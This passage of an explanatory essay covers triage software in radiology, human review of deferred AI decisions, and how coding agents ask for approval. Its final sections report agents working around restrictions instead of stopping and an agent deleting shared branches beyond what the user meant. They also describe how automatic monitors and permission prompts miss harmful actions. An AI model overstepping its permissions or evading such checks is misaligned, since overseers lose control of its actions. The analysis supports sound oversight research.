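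By mid-June 2026 the Innolitics database listed 85 clearances under the main product code, including devices for strokes, brain bleeds and appendicitis. Innolitics' *QFM · Radiological Computer-Assisted Prioritization Software For Lesions* lists another 39 under a second code, for problems such as collapsed lungs, broken ribs and suspicious mammograms. Of these 124 clearances, Aidoc has 30. There are fewer products than clearances because makers often get a new clearance for a new version.

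The newer devices check for many problems at once. In January 2026 the FDA cleared an Aidoc device for 11 findings on CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis, from appendicitis to a torn spleen. In November it cleared a device from a2z Radiology for nine findings, bringing the company's total to 26 across three devices, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026).

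In April 2026, FDA also refused a request from Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, to exempt triage devices and three other device types from its review under certain conditions. Carey reports FDA's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Under one product code for related software, every application FDA cleared over several years had been on hold at some point, partly because of problems with the performance tests. It also rejected the argument that radiologists would easily notice if a device got worse, since they often don't know the true diagnosis when they see its output.

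### Ten scans and one bleed

Suppose a radiologist has ten unread scans that take six minutes each, and one of them, at a random place in the list, shows a bleed. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, that scan waits between 0 and 54 minutes, or 27 on average. How the software changes that wait depends on what else it flags.

| What the software flags | Expected wait for the bleed |
|---|---|
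| Nothing (order of arrival) | 27 minutes |
| The bleed only | 0 minutes |
| The bleed and two harmless scans | 6 minutes |
| Two harmless scans, but not the bleed | 33 minutes |

When the software misses the bleed, the scan showing it waits six minutes longer for each wrongly flagged scan that moves ahead of it. On average, one of the two wrongly flagged scans was already ahead, so the expected delay is six minutes.

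If the software catches nine bleeds in ten and always flags two harmless scans, the expected wait for a patient with a bleed is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 33, or 8.7 minutes. Patients with a bleed wait much less on average than they would without the software, although the few whose bleeds it misses wait slightly longer. The total waiting time for the ten scans is 270 minutes in any order, so if the bleed goes first, the other nine patients wait three minutes longer on average.

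### A queueing model of the reading list

New scans keep arriving in a real hospital, so a missed bleed can also be overtaken by flagged scans that arrive after it. FDA researchers developed a way to calculate the effect. The mathematics is in Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, and the program based on it is called QuCAD. It needs the following inputs:

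- how often scans arrive
- how many radiologists are reading
- how long they take over scans with and without the disease
- what share of patients have the disease
- the software's sensitivity (the share of diseased scans it flags) and the share of other scans it flags by mistake.

The model assumes that scans arrive at random and that radiologists otherwise read them in order of arrival. It also assumes that a radiologist breaks off from an ordinary scan as soon as a flagged one appears.

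The simplest version has one radiologist, who takes s minutes per scan on average. If the radiologist is busy for a share ρ of the time, and spends a share f of the time on flagged scans, the mean waits are

- without the software: s × ρ/(1 − ρ)
- flagged scans: s × f/(1 − f)
- unflagged scans: s/((1 − f)(1 − ρ)) − s.

Suppose that scans take six minutes on average and the software flags 10% of them.

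| Mean wait | Radiologist busy 50% of the time | Radiologist busy 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Any scan, without the software | 6 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Flagged scan | 0.3 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Unflagged scan | 6.6 minutes | 60 minutes |

QuCAD calculates the average wait for patients with the disease by combining the last two rows according to the software's sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 90%, the software saves these patients about 47 minutes when the radiologist is busy 90% of the time, but only 5 minutes when the radiologist is busy half the time. Flagged scans wait less than a minute in both cases, but without the software, scans wait much longer when the radiologist is busier, so the saving is larger.

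### Lung clots at the University of Chicago

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared QuCAD's predictions with records from the University of Chicago, whose hospital had installed an Aidoc device that checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The team studied 4,694 scans of patients with a suspected clot from the 23 months before installation and 6,558 from the 29 months after. They measured the time from the end of the scan to the first radiologist's report for the 1,683 patients who had a clot.

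| Mean time to report a clot | Before | After | Time saved (95% interval) | QuCAD's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.85 to 38.6) | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min |

The saving during work hours is unlikely to be due to chance, while the saving at other times could easily be. But the two intervals overlap, so the evidence that the device helps more during work hours is weaker than the averages suggest.

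The team needed data on the hospital's whole workload to run the model, because radiologists who read clot scans also read many others. Clot scans made up only about 2% of the 527,234 records the team used. A new scan arrived every 2.17 minutes on average in work hours and every 3.19 minutes at other times. The hospital's system didn't record when a radiologist opened a scan, so the team estimated reading times from how long passed between a trainee finishing one scan and finishing the next. The estimates were 12.1 minutes for a scan with a clot and about 6.2 minutes for the rest.

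The records also didn't show how many radiologists were available. Those involved in the study said there were usually three or four, and the predictions in the table assume three. With four, QuCAD predicts almost no saving in work hours.

Using the Erlang C formula from the section on review capacity, with these arrival and reading times, three radiologists would be busy about 95% of work hours, and a scan would wait about 35 minutes on average. Four would be busy 71% of work hours, and the average wait would be just over 2 minutes. Software that moves a scan to the front can save at most the time the scan would have spent waiting. A fourth radiologist would require another salary, but would also shorten the wait for every patient, including those whose clots the software missed.

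By contrast, Thompson and colleagues calculate that the device could save nearly an hour at night, when there is one fewer radiologist and arrivals are slightly slower.

The close match between prediction and result therefore depends partly on choosing three radiologists. The model also fits the time saved better than the total time. Outside work hours, it implies that reading and reporting a clot without the device would take about 15 minutes, but the real average was 45. Reports were evidently late for reasons that the model leaves out, such as phone calls or radiologists reading scans in batches.

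The team discarded 5,327 of its initial 16,579 scans because the recorded end of the scan came after the report. Staff enter that time by hand, so some of the remaining times are probably wrong too. Thompson and colleagues argue that such errors would affect both periods equally. The second period, from about the end of 2019 to April 2022, also included much of the COVID-19 pandemic, when other things in the hospital may have changed.

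### Why other studies disagree

Thompson and colleagues did the study because earlier ones seemed to conflict. Three of those looked at scans for suspected clots. Batra's team found a statistically significant saving of 12 minutes. Rothenberg's found a drop from 52.1 minutes to 44.0, and Schmuelling's found a saving of 7 minutes, but either result could have been due to chance. All three results are consistent with a true saving of about ten minutes, so they may not conflict.

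Two studies of clots found on scans done for other reasons are harder to reconcile. Topff's team found that the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes, while Savage's team found no significant change. These scans are often not urgent, so they can wait for days at one hospital and much less at another, and the time that reordering can save varies just as widely.

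*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist Decreases Scan View* (Ginat, 2021), a study of brain bleeds, shows the same pattern within one hospital. It measured how long each of 8,723 head scans at the University of Chicago waited before a radiologist opened it.

| Patients | Mean wait, not flagged | Mean wait, flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 85 min | 72 min | 12.5 min (not significant) |
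| Inpatient | 390 min | 352 min | 37.5 min |
| Outpatient | 674 min | 70 min | 604 min |

Radiologists already read emergency scans quickly, so the software could save little time there. Outpatient scans usually wait behind the others, so when one shows an unexpected bleed, the software can get it read hours sooner. But the outpatient result rests on only 39 flagged scans. For inpatients, the median wait was 298 minutes with or without a flag. The software had flagged 41% of their scans, and a flag gives a scan little advantage if so many others have one.

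The comparison is also less direct than the clot study's, because it is between flagged and unflagged scans from the same months. If moving flagged scans up delays the others, that delay widens the gap in waiting times and looks like a benefit. In the ten-scan example, a flagged bleed waits 0 minutes and the other scans wait 30 on average, but the software shortens the bleed's wait by only 27 minutes.

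### Urgent scans that get no flag

By Ginat's figures, the software missed about 12% of bleeds, or more than 200 scans. Those scans stayed in the queue with the other unflagged scans, and the study doesn't report their waits separately. The Chicago clot study doesn't separate missed cases either. It averages the times for all patients with a clot, whether or not the software flagged them.

In theory, the more of the list the software flags, the longer a case it misses will wait. In the Chicago clot study it would have flagged only about 0.5% of everything the radiologists read, so a missed clot would have waited a few seconds longer than without the device. Devices that look for many findings could cause longer delays. Suppose a device makes 11 checks on each scan, and each check wrongly flags 2% of healthy scans. If the mistakes are independent, the device will flag about 20% of healthy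 scans. With one radiologist who is busy 90% of the time, a missed case would then wait 67 minutes on average instead of 54.

To work out how much flagging will delay the other scans, a hospital needs to know what share of its scans will get at least one flag and how many of those would have been on the list anyway, as well as the accuracy of each check. A device that covers only a small part of the list can flag a large share of the scans it checks without delaying the rest of the list much.

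A missed case can lose far more time if clinicians take the absence of a flag to mean the scan is clear. FDA's letter *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) reminded clinicians what stroke triage software is for. Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning* warns that a patient may have a blocked artery even if the software hasn't flagged one. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices*, FDA updated the letter in 2023 after a study it had funded suggested that some clinicians might not know the software was only for setting priorities.

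The concern is greatest where alerts go to a whole stroke team. A radiologist will still read the scan, but if the team stands down because no alert came, the patient may wait for treatment until the report arrives. The team is then using the software as a filter, although its maker designed it only to reorder the list.

### How radiologists respond to false flags

A flag saves time only if a radiologist acts on it. QuCAD assumes that radiologists do so at once, but Ginat notes that some prefer to finish the scan they are reading, especially if it is urgent too. With one radiologist who is busy 90% of the time and a device that flags 10% of scans, finishing the current scan first raises the average wait for a flagged scan from under 1 minute to about 6, which is still far less than the 54 minutes without the device.

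Radiologists may also look at the preview image and decide that a flagged scan can wait, because the bleed is small or the software has mistaken a flaw in the image for blood. This can be sensible, and it limits how long false flags delay other patients. But the preview is a compressed image that the maker doesn't intend for diagnosis, so a radiologist who relies on it could put off reading a scan that shows a real emergency.

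The share of flags that are false depends on how common the disease is. In Ginat's study, 86% of flags were correct. In its maker's tests, the Chicago clot device caught 90.6% of clots and wrongly flagged 10.1% of scans without a clot. About 15% of the patients scanned had a clot, so roughly six flags in ten would be correct. If equally accurate software looked for a condition that only 1% of patients have, just one flag in 12 would be correct, and radiologists might reasonably stop hurrying to open flagged scans.

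When the software flags fewer scans, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more disease. Thompson and colleagues used QuCAD to test the whole range of settings for the clot device. Flagging no scans or all of them saves no time, because the order stays the same. As the device flags more scans between those extremes, the time saved rises quickly, levels off, and then falls because false flags fill the front of the list.

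### Do patients do better?

A faster report helps a patient only if treatment also starts sooner and the time gained affects recovery. Saving twenty minutes may matter a great deal for a growing brain bleed but hardly at all for a small clot that doctors were already treating on suspicion. FDA clearance doesn't establish that a device helps patients, because most makers need to show only that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that 3 of 1,357 cleared AI devices of all kinds had been evaluated for effects on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

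One study of triage software did report a large fall in deaths. In *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation*, Kotovich, Twig and colleagues (2023) compared 289 emergency patients with brain bleeds in 2017, before an Israeli hospital installed Aidoc's software, with 298 in 2019. The share who died within 30 days fell from 27.7% to 17.5%. Deaths among stroke and heart attack patients, whose care didn't involve the software, showed no similar fall, which is evidence against a general improvement at the hospital as the explanation.

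Faster reading probably doesn't explain the result. The average time to a report fell only from 8.24 to 7.2 (the paper gives no unit), and that change could have been due to chance. The share of patients taking anti-clotting drugs, which can make a bleed worse, also fell from 42% to 29%. Kotovich and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups. They suggest that the flags may have made radiologists more alert to subtle bleeds. If so, the 2019 group might include mild cases that radiologists would have missed in 2017, which would lower the death rate even if the software saved nobody.

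The way the study counted deaths also exaggerates the fall. Its 30-day rate excluded patients who died after 30 days, when it should have counted them as alive at that point. This removed 61 patients from 2017 but only 23 from 2019, probably because the earlier group had two more years in which to die. With those patients included, 63 of 289 died within 30 days in 2017 (21.8%) and 48 of 298 in 2019 (16.1%), a difference that could be due to chance.

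Kotovich and colleagues call for a randomised trial. A hospital could run one by switching the flags on and off in randomly chosen weeks. Hiding the flags on individual scans would work less well, because a scan with a hidden flag would still wait behind the flagged ones. The trial could record how long missed cases wait as well as how many patients die. Even if the flags really cut the death rate from 21.8% to 16.1%, the trial would need roughly 1,500 patients with bleeds to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The Israeli hospital saw about 300 a year.

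## How well do people decide the cases they are sent?

In the claims example so far, reviewers have always been right. If they are right on only 80% of the 500 claims they review, they get 100 wrong, and the day's total rises from 130 errors to 230.

| Reviewers' accuracy on the 500 claims | Errors among those claims | All errors that day | Errors that review prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 130 | 170 |
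| 90% | 50 | 180 | 120 |
| 80% | 100 | 230 | 70 |
| 66% | 170 | 300 | 0 |

Reviewers who are right 66% of the time do no better than the software. They also introduce new errors. If they correct 80% of the software's 170 wrong decisions and overturn 20% of its 330 right ones, they leave 34 errors in place and add 66. About two-thirds of the customers who get a wrong decision would then have had the right one without a review.

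### Deferred cases are the hard ones

Reviewers' accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor predictor of their accuracy on deferred ones, as an experiment with wildlife photographs shows. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), people decided whether pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal, which could be far away or well camouflaged. Individual volunteers had been 96.1% accurate at this task and the model 97.2%, so the system deferred only about 1% of pictures, those on which the model was least reliable.

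The team then recruited 198 people online and asked each to judge 80 deferred pictures. With no information from the model, they were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The drop from 96.1% is somewhat exaggerated because the team chose the 80 pictures so that the model was wrong on half of them, compared with 42% of all deferred pictures. The participants also weren't the original volunteers.

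### Telling reviewers about the deferral and the prediction

Each participant saw 20 pictures in each of four conditions. The last two figures below are worked out from averages in the paper.

| Message with the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

People did better when told that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult picture, but the team didn't record how long people took. Showing them the model's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

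The harm came from wrong predictions. When people saw only a prediction and it was wrong, their accuracy was 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. Compared with no message, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while a right one raised it by only 5.1. This is probably because people and the model tend to make mistakes on the same pictures. Without seeing its predictions, people already agreed with the model on 70% of the pictures it got right but only 45% of those it got wrong, so right predictions could change fewer answers.

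If these effects held elsewhere, showing the prediction would help only when the model was right on more than about 63% of deferred cases. The insurer's software is right on 66% of the cases in its lowest band, so showing its decisions would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same results with other data or with experts. However, two wildlife specialists who took the survey also did better when they knew about the deferral.

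### When a deferral looks like a "no"

The same kind of message had a worse effect on clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each condition has its own treatment.

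The clinicians handled three written cases alone and then six with software that scored each condition from 0 to 100. In three of the six, at least one score was misleading. One group saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the misleading ones. The table covers only the conditions that the software tended to get wrong.

| | No software | Misleading score shown | Deferral message |
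|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that they gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the misleading scores got rid of the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, while the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant.

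Clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each had ticked a box beforehand to confirm that it didn't mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Bondi's participants had only one question to answer, which may be why the message helped them.

Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such software at work, missed treatments rose by 13 points after a deferral, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. People might learn from experience what a deferral means, but the experienced group also included more men, older people and physicians. The study was an online survey, and participants always saw the cases without software first.

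The finding casts some doubt on the results for CoDoC and many tests of learning to defer, because they reused decisions people had made without knowing that any software had deferred to them.

### Professionals who follow wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with a suggested rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

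| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that no AI produced these suggestions. The radiologists only believed that they came from a new AI product, so the study measures how people respond to supposed AI advice. The study also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, and part of the gap may exist because the right suggestions helped.

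Experience protected readers from AI errors more in a small 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 without AI. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

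The absence of a mark can also mislead readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study from July 2026, in which ten readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with commercial software. On the cancers that the software failed to mark, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. On healthy scans with a false mark, however, readers were right more often with the software (39%) than without it (21%).

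In other experiments, AI help improved accuracy overall. In a 2025 study, 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, according to RSNA (2025) and Technology Networks. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 658 cases, in which AI raised diagnostic accuracy most on the cases classed as difficult based on the model's confidence. Only 12 diagnoses, 0.2% of those made with AI, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

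These results are compatible with Dratsch's, because the 0.2% is a share of all diagnoses made with AI, including the many on which the AI was right, while Dratsch's low scores are for wrong suggestions only. Deferral picks out cases that the software often gets wrong. It is wrong on 170 of the 500 claims that the insurer's reviewers receive each day. If the reviewers see the software's decisions and accept even one in four of the wrong ones, about 43 errors a day remain.

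### Rare problems in a harmless queue

People miss more problems when problems are rare. In an experiment cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people remain about as good at telling them from other things but want stronger evidence before reporting one.

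Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each claim is. These impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0 for sound claims and on 2 for faulty ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who reports every claim above 1 misses 16% of faulty claims and wrongly reports 16% of sound ones. With a threshold of 1.5, the reviewer misses 31% and wrongly reports 7%. If one claim in ten is faulty, the higher threshold reduces the overall error rate from 16% to 9%. Raising the threshold is therefore reasonable if both mistakes are equally serious, but harmful if a miss is much more serious.

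Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. The shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, probably because the feedback mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which suggests that the average is an overestimate. Inattention may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases that conclusion on an experiment with 60 people.

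A system that defers suspicious cases makes problems more common in the queue, which can lead reviewers to flag more cases. For *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had 758 old mammograms read again, half of them from women who turned out to have cancer.

| | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 61% | 98% |
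| New reading, half with cancer | 81% | 67% |
| New reading with AI | 75% | 86% |

The new readers weren't told how many of the women had cancer, but they seem to have noticed that it was common and become more willing to flag it. The mix of cases may not explain the whole difference, because there were only three new readers and they had less information about each patient than the original readers did.

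Real systems may change the mix much less. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half the scans from a typical North American screening programme would raise the share with cancer only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

At the insurer, 34% of deferred claims contain an error, compared with 1.4% of the claims the software keeps. Errors are therefore rare in the random sample of kept claims that reviewers check. If reviewers miss 30% of them, the insurer will estimate that 91 errors a day go unreviewed when the true number is 130.

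### Tired reviewers

Accuracy also changes over the day. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography workshop where 197 radiologists had a specificity (the share of healthy scans they cleared) of 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In an image-labelling task, they also found nine crowdworkers who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session.

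*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that takes human fatigue into account. FALCON decides whether to send a case to a person based on the case's features and the number of cases that person has already handled. It learns by trial and error, with upper and lower limits on the share of cases that go to the person.

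Zhang and colleagues simulated the fatigue with a curve, based on psychological research, in which accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines. In one version it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods on four image datasets at the same coverage. But the simulated person's accuracy depended only on workload, not on how hard the image was. The person also never recovered within a session, so the tests can't show whether a break would work better than sending fewer cases.

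Even so, a drop in reviewers' accuracy during the day could matter to the insurer. Suppose each reviewer is right on 90% of the first 20 claims of the day and 70% of the last 15. The average is 81%, which looks acceptable. But the software alone is right on 66% of these claims, so a late review improves accuracy by only 4 points. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, each late review saves an average of 4, which is less than it costs.

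### Changing what the reviewer sees

An organisation can hide the software's decision from reviewers, and Bondi's results support doing so when that decision is often wrong. Letting reviewers look at the case before they see the decision may not be enough. In Jabbour's study, clinicians read the patient's details before they saw the scores, but misleading scores still lowered their accuracy, perhaps because they didn't have to commit to an answer first. Bondi and colleagues cite earlier work in which making people think before relying on AI reduced overreliance, but that work didn't involve deferral.

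Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the software is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA. These were proposals rather than test results. Confidence scores alone don't seem to protect people from the software's mistakes, since Jabbour's clinicians saw a score for every condition and the readers in the 2026 mammography study saw a score beside each mark.

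Evidence that a reviewer can check may be more useful. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cited support for its suggestions to people reviewing court cases that a defendant hadn't answered. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points across 204 paired comparisons. There was no sign that people missed more defects, but the cases contained few defects.

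Researchers have tested simple messages more than explanations. Bondi and Jabbour told people that the model had deferred but not why, so their results don't show whether a specific reason, such as "the repair bill doesn't match the photographs", would help. General warnings may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 experiment with 175 students, found that a warning reduced how much people adopted the AI's bias.

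### Time and authority

Evidence from visual searches for rare targets suggests that giving reviewers more time may not help. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed remedies, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. A claims reviewer might make better use of extra minutes, for example by phoning a garage. But if the average review took 15 minutes instead of 12, the insurer's team could complete only 420 of the 500 claims deferred to it each day.

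Reviewers also need to feel free to disagree with the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overruling it should not harm the careers of reviewers who have speed targets. This advice is sensible, but no experiment seems to have tested whether it makes reviewers more accurate. The insurer could run one by dropping the daily target for a random half of its reviewers and comparing the two groups' accuracy on claims with known answers.

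### Mixing in known cases

Adding cases with known problems to the queue can help people find rare problems. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one part of the session, the team added 50 displays with known answers and told the students afterwards whether a T had been present. The students then found more of the Ts in the other displays, and false alarms remained below 2.2%. It made no clear difference whether the extra displays came in one block or throughout the session.

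Feedback after every case made the problem worse in Caruso's analysis, but here it came with an improvement. Becker's later experiments suggest that the improvement comes from the known cases making targets seem more common, not from the feedback. The known cases also helped mainly with targets that resembled the known ones. An insurer that planted only wrong refusals might therefore do little to help its reviewers spot wrong payments.

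Airports already do something similar. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, notifies screeners when they have spotted one, and records each person's results. Airports use this mainly for training and monitoring, but Becker and colleagues suggest it might also improve detection directly.

Known cases also take up review time. The insurer's team has almost none to spare, so the insurer would have to defer fewer real claims or hire another reviewer.

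### Second opinions

If two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time judge every deferred claim independently, and a third who is equally accurate settles disagreements, they will be right on 89.6% of claims. The insurer would then have 52 errors among its 500 deferred claims instead of 100. But every claim would need two reviews, and the 32% on which the reviewers disagreed would need a third, so the team would have to complete 1,160 reviews a day, more than twice its capacity.

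Reviewers tend to find the same cases hard, which makes a second opinion less useful. If each reviewer has only a 40% chance of being right about a claim, a majority vote of three independent reviewers lowers the chance to 35%. Becker and colleagues report that having two people search for rare targets helped in one study but not in another.

Discussion between reviewers can remove correct flags as well as false ones. In Al-Bazzaz's study, two radiologists discussed every mammogram that either reader had flagged. In the original screening, 20 of the flagged women were cleared after discussion, of whom 11 were healthy and 9 had cancer. In the new reading without AI, 13 were cleared, of whom 11 had cancer.

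## When should an AI agent stop and ask?

The insurer's software makes one decision on each claim. An AI agent takes many steps to finish a task, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages, and it may need a person's approval at any of them. Suppose the insurer uses an agent that takes 20 steps to settle a claim and asks for approval at a random 2% of steps. With 10,000 claims a day, reviewers would get 4,000 requests instead of 500 deferred claims, and about a third of claims would wait for a person at least once.

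Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. If the agent opens the wrong customer's policy at step 2, every later step may follow sensibly from that mistake, and a reviewer who sees only the request to pay at step 20 may find nothing wrong. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete all 20 correctly only about 82% of the time.

Some actions are irreversible. A reviewer can overturn a refusal the next day but can't unsend an email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's Claude models to classify nearly a million actions by customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Asking only about those would mean far fewer requests than asking about every action, but the system has to recognise irreversible actions before they happen.

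### What makes an agent ask

Many agents ask when an action needs a permission they don't have. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach, and requests approval to act outside it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can read files without asking. It originally asked before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

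Other triggers depend on the kind of action. Anthropic and OpenAI have published similar lists of actions that their automatic checks should stop. Both include destroying data, sending private information to untrusted places, searching for passwords and other credentials, and weakening security. Anthropic's list also includes changes to shared systems.

The kind of action is not always enough to determine whether an agent should ask, because the same command may be what one user wants and a disaster for another. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a project). The agent tried to delete versions on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Some products therefore use a second model to evaluate each risky action. OpenAI's version does this based on the user's intent, the environment, the security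 policy and the likely impact.

An agent can also stop because it is uncertain. Anthropic found that Claude Code most often stopped work to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases and to get approval for an action in 11%. It asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as evidence that Claude can partly tell when it is uncertain, but warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

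This trigger has the same weakness as a confidence score because an agent that wrongly treats an action as permitted has no reason to ask. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases, all with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. An organisation that needs a firm limit should enforce it through permissions or a separate check rather than rely on the agent to stop.

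### What people do with the requests

Users of Claude Code approved 97% of its permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one in 500 were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.8%. The rejected plans are also weak evidence of closer attention, since a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

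An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automatic check blocked 89.0% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. It missed only 6 that they rejected, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. The experiment also can't show how the check compares with an expert who reads every command closely.

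Many users had already turned off permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. In its earlier data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. But an interruption can come too late to prevent an irreversible action. Users interrupted most often to supply missing information or a correction (32%), rather than for safety. The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

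### Forty prompts a day

Suppose a user gets 40 prompts a day and spends 30 seconds on each, or 20 minutes a day. If one prompt in 500 is for a harmful action, the user sees one about every 12 working days, after more than four hours of reading prompts. The visual search experiments described earlier suggest that harmful actions this rare are easy to miss.

A user who rejects 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers did, will stop one about every 92 working days, after about 31 hours of reading prompts. The prompts are worth that time only if a harmful action would take more than 31 hours of work to fix. For a user who caught every harmful action, the threshold would be about four hours.

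The user also has little reason to stay attentive. Approving each prompt in 2 seconds saves nearly 19 minutes a day and does no harm on 11 days out of 12. Telling users to read more carefully is unlikely to help for long, because nearly every prompt they read will be harmless.

### Replacing prompts with automatic checks

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Claude can read files and edit the user's own project without a check, but a second model judges riskier actions. When the second model blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

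OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, partly because agents that keep waiting for approval get less done. OpenAI reports that Codex now stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in its manual mode, and that the reviewing agent approves about 99% of the requests it checks. Users still decide whether Codex may control other apps on their computer. In Cursor, another coding tool, the automatic check blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. These figures measure convenience more than safety, since a check that approved everything would never interrupt anyone.

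Anthropic tested its check on 10,000 actions by agents that its staff were using, and the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

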